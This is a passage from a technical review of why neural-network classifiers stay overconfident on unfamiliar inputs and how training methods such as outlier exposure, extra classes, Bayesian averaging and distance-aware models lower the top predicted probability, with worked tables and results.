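The evidence from text is weaker than that from images. To strengthen the shift in the Amazon data, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that classifiers tend to give their errors a lower top probability even on familiar data, so this selection alone could bring the predictions closer to the OCS.

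### How the signal fades

To find the cause, Kang and colleagues measured the size of the signal inside the networks, $\|W\phi\|^2$, where $\phi$ is a layer's incoming features and $W$ is its weight matrix. They used increasingly rotated digits and increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. In the later layers, the signal shrank as the shift grew, and it shrank more with each layer.

The direction of the features explains much of this. A trained weight matrix responds strongly to features in only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. As the shift grew, a smaller share of the features lay along those directions.

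Suppose that a last layer receives two features but uses only the first. The logit is half of that feature for cat, zero for dog and minus half of it for horse:

| Input | Features | Share of squared length used | Logits | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 6, 1 | 97% | 3, 0, −3 | 0.950 |
| Noisy photograph | 1, 6 | 3% | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.506 |
| Static | 0, 6 | 0% | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 |

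The features of the clear and the noisy photograph have the same total length, but the layer picks up much less of the noisy one.

When no signal gets through, the output depends only on the biases, the constants each layer adds. Kang and colleagues calculated what their trained networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero. The result closely matched the OCS for both a network trained with cross-entropy and one trained with squared error.

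They found the same pattern in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and images in other artistic styles. They also saw similar trends in networks with no normalisation, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. So reversion doesn't depend on layer normalisation, which keeps logits from growing without bound.

The mechanism also fits the two known cases in which predictions moved away from the OCS. On digits altered to cause errors, the features were larger at every layer than on ordinary digits. Kang and colleagues suggest that searching for a misleading image aligns its features with the weights. In the age-estimating network, speckled noise enlarged the features of an inner layer, while blur, which moved the predictions towards the OCS, shrank them. Kang and colleagues were not certain why the two distortions had opposite effects. It is therefore easier to use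 the mechanism to explain a known result than to predict the effect of a new kind of distortion.

### What the theorem on fading signals assumes

Kang and colleagues also proved a version of this for simplified networks with ReLU activations, no biases and a single output $f(x)$. The inputs have a length of at most 1 and belong to one of two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Training minimizes the loss $e^{-y f(x)}$ by gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

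Earlier theory shows that such training favours small weights that still separate the classes by a margin. In deep and wide networks, this makes each weight matrix nearly rank one, which means that it responds to a single direction $v$:

$$W\phi \approx s \, (v \cdot \phi) \, u$$

Here $s$ is a number and $u$ is the direction of the result. Features at right angles to $v$ disappear, however large they are.

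The theorem applies if, at any one layer, the features of OOD inputs have an average length of at most $\epsilon$ along the relevant direction. The average size of the final output is then at most a constant times the sum of $\epsilon$ and a remainder that depends on the network's depth. One layer that blocks the signal is enough to make the output small, because later layers cannot restore it. A companion result shows that the features of training inputs must stay above a certain size, because the network could not separate the classes without them.

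It is an assumption that OOD features have little or no component along the direction $v$. Kang and colleagues expect this because training never adjusts the network to such inputs, and their measurements on real networks support it.

When the simplified network has a single bias, added at the end, training makes that bias proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples nearest the boundary between the classes. If 50 of these examples are positive and 50 are negative, the bias is zero, and both classes get equal probability when the signal disappears. This matches the OCS if the whole training set is also balanced. If 90% of the training examples are positive but the examples near the boundary are evenly split, the network reverts to equal probabilities instead of the OCS.

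### Direction and size

The theorem about near-certainty and the experiments on reversion describe different ways of leaving the training data. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. The gap between two logits is therefore the length of the input multiplied by a factor that depends only on its direction:

$$g(x) = \|x\| \; g\!\left(\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right)$$

Adding noise to a photograph, rotating it or replacing it with a sketch mainly changes the direction. Multiplying every pixel by a constant changes only the length. Suppose that the gap per unit of length is 4 for a familiar image and 0.2 for a noise image:

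| Input | Length | Gap | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 1 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Noise | 1 | 0.2 | 0.550 |
| The same noise, 20 times larger | 20 | 4 | 0.982 |
| The same noise, 50 times larger | 50 | 10 | >0.9999 |

The top probability falls when noise replaces the image, then rises to near-certainty as the noise grows. Kang and colleagues' theorem limits the length to 1, so it covers only the first two rows. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies further down the table. Biases make the formula inexact, but their effect shrinks as the input grows.

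Keeping inputs in the valid range does not guarantee that the top probability will fall, though. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise and then clipped it to valid pixel values, and their ordinary networks were nearly always confident about it. A bounded input can still have features that align with the weights.

Rocha and colleagues also reconcile the two findings. They observe that softmax probabilities can't exceed 1, that normalisation layers keep activations bounded, and that a network's output on distant, high-dimensional inputs may depend on little more than its biases. They therefore restrict their own claim of divergence to networks that predict an unbounded value and have no normalisation. This restriction can be misleading for classifiers, because their logits can still grow without limit.

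They add that reverting to a constant can be more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer than an absurd one. That is a serious concern for a predicted age or price. But when a classifier reverts to even class shares, its top probability is low, which warns anyone who checks it.

### Filtering and the last layer

In published tests, softmax probabilities typically separate familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, even though researchers often say these probabilities cannot be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues give two reasons for this discrepancy.

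One explanation is that deep networks act as filters. Their layers learn to detect the features that distinguish the training classes, and unfamiliar images seldom contain those features in the usual combinations. To test this, Pearce and colleagues shrank digits to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, which allows $2^{81}$ possible images. They drew more than 100 million of these at random and selected those with the highest top probabilities. The selected images were noisy, but all had features resembling the digits the network assigned them to.

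Filtering needs many input dimensions and several layers. With only two inputs, a network has little to extract, and the easiest way to create an outlier is to scale up a training example. Pearce and colleagues therefore consider the common two-dimensional plots of overconfident networks a poor guide to image classifiers.

The other reason lies in the last layer, which has one set of weights per class. In trained networks these point in directions spread almost evenly around the feature space. Features that match no class well then tend to fall near the boundaries between classes, where the top probability is low. Pearce and colleagues checked this by fixing the last layer in various arrangements and training the rest of a small network on three classes of digits. The unfamiliar images showed clothing:

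| Last layer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | 99.5% | 0.986 |
| Fixed, evenly spread | 99.6% | 0.989 |
| Fixed, three uneven arrangements | 99.2% to 99.5% | 0.695 to 0.736 |

Held-out accuracy barely changed, while the separation became much worse with uneven weights.

Pearce and colleagues combine the two reasons in one formula for the top probability:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1) \exp\!\left[-\|z\| \left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right]}$$

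Here $\|z\|$ is the length of the feature vector that reaches the last layer, and $\theta$ is the angle between that vector and the weights of the best-matching class. With ten classes, a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.9, the top probability is 0.95. It drops to 0.59 if the cosine falls to 0.4, and to 0.24 if the length also falls to 2. Kang and colleagues' fading signal corresponds to a shorter length, and an unfamiliar combination of features corresponds to a smaller cosine. The formula simplifies by assuming perfectly spread weights and an equally poor match with every other class.

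The top probability still separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs far from perfectly. Pearce and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC of the top probability ranged from 0.786 for CIFAR-100 to 0.963 for digits. To find the causes of the failures, they compared softmax scores with a statistical model of where the training features lie in the last layer. The average AUROC was 0.884 for a softmax score based on all the class probabilities and 0.926 for the statistical model. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to the softmax, which can produce confident predictions in regions that contain no training features.

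They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where an unfamiliar image has nearly the same last-layer features as a familiar one, so no score computed from those features can tell the two apart. This split depends on how good the statistical model is, because any flaw in the model is counted as overlap. If the split is roughly right, runaway confidence far from the data caused less of the problem in these tests than the loss of information before the last layer.

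Networks that had first trained on ImageNet did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.990 for the top probability. But Pearce and colleagues tested them on other data, including satellite images, pets and flowers, and used a different network design. Part of the improvement may be due to an easier task.

### Newer networks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and image-text models, which learn from pictures paired with captions. These studies mostly measure something other than how much the top predicted probability falls.

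Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers in 2025. Some, including vision transformers, started from random weights. Others started from large pretrained models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images and text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The classifiers built on pretrained models were consistently better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images.

A classifier can be better calibrated under shift without its top probability falling further. Suppose two classifiers both have an MMC of 0.95 on familiar images and 0.80 on shifted ones, a fall of 0.15. If one labels 60% of the shifted images correctly and the other 78%, their MMCs exceed their accuracies by 0.20 and 0.02, so the second is much better calibrated on average. Pretraining could improve calibration in this way, by preserving accuracy. The shifts in the study, such as new scanners and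 locations, also keep the original classes, so the calibration results do not cover inputs far from the training data.

Work on image-text models has a similar gap. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests CLIP on newly collected, distorted and unusually difficult ImageNet pictures. It compares how well different scores pick out CLIP's errors. That depends on how each score ranks the pictures, not on how far the average top probability falls.

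Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, looked inside image networks. For each class, they recorded how often each connection in a layer made a significant contribution, and then measured how much these patterns differed between classes. The average difference was much smaller on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other artistic styles:

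| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 0.121 | 0.034 |

This agrees with the idea that class-specific signals weaken on unfamiliar styles, and it extends the evidence to a vision transformer. The evidence is indirect, though, because later layers could still produce a high top probability from weak differences. ImageNet-R also contains only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which may explain part of the change.

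*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) examines top probabilities directly and finds that ordinary networks still give very high ones to some inputs that are clearly outside their classes. A low MMC can hide such cases. For example, if 95 noise images get a top probability of 0.15 and five get 0.99, the MMC is only 0.19.

None of these recent studies measures the MMC of a current vision transformer or image-text model as its inputs change from familiar images, through increasing shift, to noise. Older results cannot replace that measurement, because some newer image models are underconfident on familiar inputs. Their top probability starts lower, so it can't fall as far. If one network's top probability falls from 0.95 to 0.30 and another's falls from 0.77 to 0.30, the second has a smaller fall even though both have the same top probability on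 noise.

The gap is wider for text. DistilBERT, the most recent text classifier in these experiments, dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so its results are weak evidence about today's large language models. When a large language model acts as a classifier, its softmax normally covers a whole vocabulary and not just the class names, so an evaluator has to decide whether to count the probability that goes to other words. If the model gives "positive" 0.06, "negative" 0.04 and all other words 0.90, the top class probability is 0.06 using the raw values and 0.60 after rescaling the two labels to sum to one.

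## Which training methods make the top probability fall, and at what cost?

Ordinary training includes no unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have tried several ways to make the top probability fall on them. Some add noise or unrelated photographs to the training set, or add a class for such inputs. Others average predictions over many plausible sets of weights, or tie the network's uncertainty to distance from the training data. Most of these methods barely change accuracy, but only some guarantee anything about inputs that grow without limit.

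### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues add noise images to each training batch and penalise confident predictions on them. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \; + \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\log c(Z)\big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on $N$ labelled examples. In the second, $Z$ is a random noise image, $c(Z)$ is its top probability, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. With ten classes, $\log c(Z)$ is 0 when one class gets probability 1 and −2.30 when every class gets 0.1, so training pushes the predictions on noise towards equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so noise makes up half of each batch.

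Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) replaces each noise image with the worst picture near it. The second term becomes

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u - Z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \log c(u)\Big]$$

The search for $u$ works like the earlier test on noise images, with the same limit of $\epsilon = 0.3$ per pixel. It takes 40 steps for each image, so ACET needs about as much computing time as adversarial training.

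Here are fuller results for the three CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier, where adversarial noise means noise images after the 200-step search:

| | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| MMC on held-out images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| MMC on noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| MMC on adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| MMC on house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
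| MMC on CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| MMC on classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

The test errors, all within half a percentage point of each other, give no hint of the differences on noise.

Both methods also lowered the MMC on house numbers, which neither used in training, but not on CIFAR-100 or classrooms. Hein and colleagues observe that the top probability is harder to reduce when the new images have a similar structure to the training images. This explanation fits their networks trained on house numbers, whose MMC on classrooms fell from 0.722 with ordinary training to 0.364 with CEDA and 0.148 with ACET. Training with noise therefore seems to lower the top probability on images unlike the training images, and classroom photographs seem too similar in structure to CIFAR-10 images for this to happen.

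The methods need no extra data except noise, and they have little effect on accuracy. The largest increase in error was on CIFAR-100, from 31.97% to 32.74% with CEDA. However, they don't guarantee a low top probability far from the training data, because the network is still a ReLU network. For CIFAR-100, multiplying noise by about 10 was enough to reach a top probability of 99.9%, with or without ACET.

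### Training on unrelated photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues use real images or text in place of noise, a method they call outlier exposure. For each outlier $x'$, the loss includes the cross-entropy between an even split and the classifier's probabilities:

$$-\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

Like the CEDA penalty, this penalty is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, but it depends on every class, not only the top one. With three classes, probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 have a penalty of 1.84, compared with 1.10 for equal thirds. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001 have a higher penalty of 2.77, even though the top probability is lower, because the penalty rises steeply as any probability approaches zero.

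The engineer has to find suitable outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this means scraping, downloading or curating data unlike the training data. If the outliers for a CIFAR-10 network included many trucks, training would lower the network's top probability on trucks, which are one of its own classes.

Rashid and colleagues tested outlier exposure with 300,000 assorted photographs, using the threshold that lets 95% of familiar images pass. For a CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the share of classroom photographs that passed from 50.1% to 6.1%, and the share of CIFAR-100 images from 58.8% to 33.4%. Training with noise had failed on both kinds of image. But for a CIFAR-100 network shown CIFAR-10 images, the share rose from 79.2% to 80.7%, so real outliers don't always help with closely related classes.

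Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and falling from 77.3% to 77.1% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure doesn't guarantee a low top probability far from the data either. When Rashid and colleagues multiplied noise by 10,000, all of it passed the threshold for both networks.

### Attacks in both directions

ACET protects against attackers who alter an unfamiliar image to raise its top probability. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) point out in *HALO* that an attacker can also alter a familiar image so that the system rejects it. This might make a self-driving car ignore a valid road sign, whereas the first kind of attack might keep it from detecting fog on the road.

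Lyons Keenan and colleagues train against both attacks. Their method adapts TRADES, an earlier form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and for a slightly altered copy. It also uses "helper" examples, an idea from earlier work on classification. A helper is an image altered twice as much as the attack allows and labelled by an ordinary network. Training on helpers makes the network less likely to keep the same prediction after larger changes, which might alter what the image shows.

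On the OpenOOD datasets, HALO's AUROC for unaltered images was on average 3.15 points higher than the next best method's. The gain was 8.99 points when an attacker altered only familiar images, 6.79 when the attacker altered only unfamiliar ones, and 5.44 when the attacker altered both. AUROC measures ranking, so these gains don't measure how far the top probability fell.

### An extra class that wins far away

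Adding a "none of these" class does not by itself solve the problem. Far from the data, an ordinary ReLU network becomes certain of some class, and that need not be the new one. Rashid and colleagues therefore calculate the extra class's logit differently. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's features $\phi_j(x)$ plus a constant. The extra logit uses the squares of those features:

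$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j \, \phi_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

If the features keep growing, their squares eventually outgrow any weighted sum of the features. Rashid and colleagues proved that no original class's probability can then approach 1 as the input grows, whatever the network's design. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, they proved that the extra class's probability approaches 1 in almost every direction.

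Suppose that the logits are $2s$ for cat, $s$ for dog and 0 for horse, where $s$ is the strength of the features, and that the extra logit is $s^2/2 - 4$:

| $s$ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.865 | 0.964 | 0.119 | <0.0001 |
| Extra class | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.881 | >0.9999 |
| Cat, if only the three animals count | 0.867 | 0.982 | 0.998 | >0.9999 |

The probabilities of the three original classes go to zero, so the largest of them falls below one third, its usual minimum. But the extra class's probability goes to 1, so an evaluator who included it in the MMC would find no fall. Discarding the extra class and rescaling the others would bring back the original overconfidence. The top probability therefore falls only if the evaluator leaves out the extra class without rescaling, and the method is best understood as a rejection signal.

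Training uses the same 300,000 photographs, now labelled as members of the extra class. The table compares this with other methods. The shares for real images are averages over six unfamiliar sets, two of which contain noise with normal pixel values:

| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Unfamiliar images that pass, CIFAR-10 | The same, CIFAR-100 | Noise × 10,000 that passes, CIFAR-10 |
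|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 77.3% | 51.1% | 77.2% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 77.1% | 11.7% | 60.2% | 100% |
| Extra class, ordinary logit | 92.8% | 73.6% | 5.7% | 27.5% | 20% |
| Extra class, squared features | 93.5% | 71.9% | 6.0% | 25.9% | 0% |
| Squared features, added by fine-tuning | 94.5% | 76.8% | 12.0% | 39.5% | 0% |

The 20% for the ordinary extra class is an average over five training runs, with a standard error of 20 points, which would result if one run failed completely and the other four succeeded completely. Squaring the features removed this variation between runs but made little difference for images within the valid range.

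The loss of accuracy is clearest on CIFAR-100, where training from scratch with the squared features lowered it by 5.4 points. Fine-tuning an already trained network lowered it by only 0.5 points, but more unfamiliar images passed as familiar.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

Standard training gives each weight in a network a single value, though other values would fit the data almost as well. Networks with these other values make similar predictions on inputs like the training data but can make different predictions on other inputs. Bayesian methods treat the weights as uncertain and average the predicted probabilities over many plausible values, which lowers the top probability when the predictions differ.

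In *Being Bayesian*, Kristiadi and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which places a bell curve around the trained weights. The curve is wider in directions where changing the weights would raise the loss more slowly. An engineer can apply the method to a finished network, or to its last layer alone.

For two classes, let $g(x)$ be the gap between the logits with the trained weights, and $v(x)$ the variance of that gap across the plausible weights. The averaged top probability is approximately

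$$c(x) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{|g(x)|}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} v(x)}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The denominator shrinks the gap but never changes its sign, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. If the input grows by a factor $\alpha$, the gap and the square root of the variance both eventually grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so the ratio approaches a constant.

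Kristiadi and colleagues proved an upper limit on the resulting top probability. When only the last layer is uncertain, the limit is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8} \lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

where $\|\mu\|$ is the length of the vector of trained last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain. The limit is always below 1, but it can be useless in practice. If the length is 10 and the smallest variance is 0.01, it differs from 1 by less than $10^{-69}$. They proved a similar limit for uncertainty in all layers, again only for two classes.

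With more classes they relied on experiments. Two of their networks gave these MMCs:

| Network and images | Ordinary | Last layer uncertain | All layers uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: held-out | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.929 |
| Digits: clothing | 0.663 | 0.560 | 0.399 |
| Digits: noise × 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-10: held-out | 0.971 | 0.928 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-10: house numbers | 0.625 | 0.459 | 0.430 |
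| CIFAR-10: noise × 2,000 | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.618 |

Treating only the last layer as uncertain nearly solved the problem of enlarged noise for CIFAR-10 but did almost nothing for digits. On house numbers, it made the CIFAR-10 network's top probability fall by 0.469 instead of 0.346. The AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964, so most of the extra fall didn't help to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

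The Laplace approximation needs no new training images, but someone has to choose how uncertain the weights are before the data narrow that uncertainty. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the amount using a validation set and images of random noise. More uncertainty also lowers the top probability on familiar images. In a test with two kinds of digit, the average top probability (MMC) on held-out images dropped from 0.999 to 0.794. Predictions for the CIFAR-10 test images took 1.2 seconds with the ordinary network, 1.7 seconds when only the last layer's weights were uncertain, and 151 seconds when all the weights were.

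### From below 1 to equal probabilities

The averaged top probability stops short of the floor because the gap and its standard deviation grow at the same rate. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, make the standard deviation grow faster. They add to each logit a random function that averages zero, and whose variance at input $x$ is

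$$k(x, x) = \frac{s^2}{3D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} |x_i|^3$$

Here $D$ is the number of input values and $s^2$ is a scale the engineer chooses. The function is equivalent to infinitely many ReLU units spread along each input axis, so new ones keep switching on as the input moves outward. Its variance is close to zero near the origin, where the engineer centres the training data. Far from the origin, it grows with the cube of the distance, so the ratio of the gap to its standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$.

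Take a gap of $2\alpha$ and a variance of $4\alpha^2$, to which the extension adds $\alpha^3$:

| Factor $\alpha$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.881 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 |
| Uncertain weights | 0.777 | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| With the extension | 0.762 | 0.701 | 0.578 | 0.508 |

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the probabilities approach $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$ and any nonzero starting input. The proof uses two standard approximations, one for the network and one for the average over weights. The average logits stay the same, so accuracy should stay nearly the same, and in their tests it changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

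On noise multiplied by 2,000, the extension lowered the average top probability (MMC) of a CIFAR-10 network with uncertain weights in all layers from 0.645 to 0.299. For house numbers, it fell from 0.634 to 0.275. The lowest possible value is 0.100 in both cases, but these predictions average only ten sampled sets of weights. If ten networks each put all their probability on one of ten classes at random, the class chosen most often gets a probability of 0.275 on average. Using so few samples can therefore account for most or all of the remaining gap.

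The cubic variance is tiny for ordinary pictures, so Kristiadi and colleagues also add random functions to the network's inner layers. An unrelated image can have unusual features there even if its pixel values are normal. For the digit network, adding these functions reduced the MMC from 0.957 to 0.151 on noise with normal pixel values and from 0.646 to 0.181 on images of clothing.

A CIFAR-10 network's mean maximum confidence (MMC) was again harder to lower on CIFAR-100 images. When Kristiadi and colleagues chose the scales using only CIFAR-10 images, it fell from 0.660 to just 0.653. Adding noise images lowered it to 0.556, but also lowered the MMC on held-out CIFAR-10 images from 0.934 to 0.859, well below the network's accuracy of 94.3%.

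### Keeping track of distance

Distance-aware models make uncertainty depend directly on how far an input is from the training data. They often use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its examples. Gaussian processes work poorly on raw pixels, so researchers usually apply them to a network's features. However, the network may give an input far from the training data the same features as a familiar one.

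SNGP, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, tries to prevent this by making the features $h(x)$ preserve distances approximately:

$$L_1 \|x - x'\| \le \|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L_2 \|x - x'\|$$

It uses residual layers, which add a correction to their input, and limits how much each correction can stretch distances. If that limit is a factor of 0.5, the whole layer multiplies any distance by between 0.5 and 1.5, so two different inputs can never end up with the same features. The guarantee weakens with depth, though, since ten such layers could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

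In their first paper, Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks with a Gaussian process as the last layer but without that restriction on distances. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the CIFAR-10 network's MMC was 0.565, compared with 0.987 for an ordinary network. But on classroom photographs it was 0.779, slightly higher than the ordinary network's 0.745.

Training a classifier to preserve distances between inputs can lower its accuracy. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) compares an input's features with a central point for each class, and adds a training penalty to keep the features sensitive to changes in the input. In results that Kristiadi and colleagues reprint, the penalty raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

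Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, avoid retraining. They start from a Bayesian network and change the prior, the spread of weights that it assumes before taking the data into account. For an input $x$, the standard deviation of the prior is

$$\sigma_0 + e^{\phi} \min_i \|h(x) - h(x_i)\|$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the training inputs and $\phi$ is a number that the engineer tunes. At a training input the distance is zero, so the usual prior applies. If $\sigma_0$ is 1, $e^{\phi}$ is 0.5 and the nearest training example is 10 away, the standard deviation is 6.

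Calculating a new average over weights for every input would take too long, so Detommaso and colleagues reuse one set of sampled weights and change how much each sample counts for each input. Applying this method to an existing model takes little computation and doesn't change its training. But if every sampled network gives "cat" a probability above 0.99, no weighted average of them can go below 0.99. The method also measures distance from the training data using the trained network's own features, so a far input with familiar features gets little extra uncertainty.

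Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) instead fits a bell curve to each class's features after training and measures how typical a new input's features are. This produces a separate score and leaves the top probability unchanged. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, DDU rejected all the noise multiplied by 10,000 and didn't change accuracy. But it did worse on CIFAR-100 images, letting 71.0% through, compared with 58.8% using the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's top probability.

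### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Training it requires no outliers, but the computation grows with the number of networks. It also improves accuracy, which rose from 94.3% to 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 79.5% on CIFAR-100 in Kristiadi and colleagues' later paper.

Ulmer and Cinà's result on averaged networks implies that an ensemble's top probability is low far from the data only if its members disagree. If five members each picked one of ten classes at random, the most popular class would get 0.36 of the votes on average. But members trained on the same data may well agree. On noise with normal pixel values, the digit ensemble's MMC was 0.999, compared with 1.000 for a single network.

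The effect was moderate on real images. The CIFAR-10 ensemble had an MMC of 0.707 on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.794 for a single network, and 0.597 on house numbers, compared with 0.625. But the ensemble was worse at filtering out house numbers despite its lower MMC, as 37.0% of them passed the 95% threshold, compared with 29.3% for the single network.

### Distorted photographs

A method that lowers the top probability on noise could also lower it too much on a blurred photograph that the network still recognises. Kristiadi and colleagues tested this on distorted CIFAR-10 images, averaging over all the distortions:

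| Method | Accuracy | MMC | MMC minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.739 | 0.887 | 0.148 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.842 | 0.103 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.752 | 0.840 | 0.088 |
| Last layer uncertain | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.061 |
| With the extension, tuned on familiar images | 0.738 | 0.796 | 0.058 |
| With the extension, tuned on noise as well | 0.738 | 0.717 | −0.021 |

All the methods reduced overconfidence here. The version tuned on noise went slightly too far on average, as it had on undistorted images.

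Studies disagree on whether outlier exposure worsens calibration on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues report that it raised calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 8.1 to 25.0, while ACET raised it to 10.1. Rashid and colleagues found almost no change on CIFAR-100, from 13.3 to 13.1, and an improvement on CIFAR-10, from 10.6 to 6.1. The figures from Kristiadi and colleagues don't appear to follow the standard definition of calibration error. They list 13.9 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but with an accuracy of 94.3% and an MMC of 0.970, its standard calibration error could be at most 8.7 percentage points. Their figures are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging the size of the error.

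Extra-class methods risk giving probability to the extra class on distorted images, because these can resemble the outliers. In Rashid and colleagues' tests on distorted CIFAR-10 images, calibration worsened most for the ordinary network, followed by the network with an ordinary extra class. Outlier exposure did best, and the fine-tuned network with squared features was a close second. On digits rotated by more than 30 degrees, that fine-tuned network had the lowest calibration error.

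## Does a lower top probability predict errors and support abstaining?

A fall in top probability is most useful if errors rise with it. Over a set of new inputs, the size of the fall might show how much accuracy a classifier has lost. For a single input, a low top probability might be a reason to ignore the prediction and ask a person instead.

### Estimating lost accuracy without labels

Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and wants to know how accurate its classifier will be on the new, unlabelled images. The classifier's average top probability (MMC) would equal its accuracy if it were perfectly calibrated on these images, but classifiers are usually overconfident on shifted data, so the MMC tends to overestimate accuracy. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, therefore use the fall in MMC from held-out validation images to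 the new ones, which they call the difference of confidences. The simplest estimate subtracts this difference from the validation accuracy, which assumes that accuracy falls by one point for every point the MMC falls. Guillory and colleagues also fit a regression on labelled shifted images, such as artificially distorted photographs, to estimate how much accuracy usually drops for a given fall in MMC.

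For example, a classifier has an accuracy of 0.80 and an MMC of 0.86 on validation photographs. On blurred copies its accuracy is 0.65 and its MMC is 0.76, so a fall of 0.10 goes with a loss of 0.15. On unlabelled sketches its MMC is 0.66:

| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|
| MMC alone | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Subtract the fall | 0.80 − 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Scale the fall as on the blurred copies | 0.80 − 1.5 × 0.20 | 0.50 |

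Guillory and colleagues tested these methods on 12 kinds of ImageNet network. They fitted the regression on distorted photographs and then estimated accuracy on natural shifts, including sketches, art and video frames. The average errors were:

| Estimate | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy stays the same | 23 |
| MMC alone | 9.2 |
| Subtract the fall | 7.2 |
| Fall with regression | 5.0 |

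The regression on the fall in top probability reduced the MMC's error by about 46%. Measures of how easily a separate classifier can tell the new images from the old ones did hardly better than assuming no change in accuracy. Kang and colleagues built their OOD score on the same idea, so a high OOD score is weak evidence of lost accuracy, at least for an engineer who has only distorted images to learn from.

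The method depends on the data used to fit the regression. For networks whose own training included distorted images, the fall on such images was a poor guide to natural shifts, and the improvement shrank or disappeared. For two kinds of blur, the MMC alone gave better estimates than the fall did. The largest errors were on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a classifier had mislabelled them. Accuracy there was 87 points lower on average, and the estimates from the fall were off by 39 points. Fitting the regression on natural shifts instead of distortions reduced the error to 29 points.

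### Adding distance from the training data

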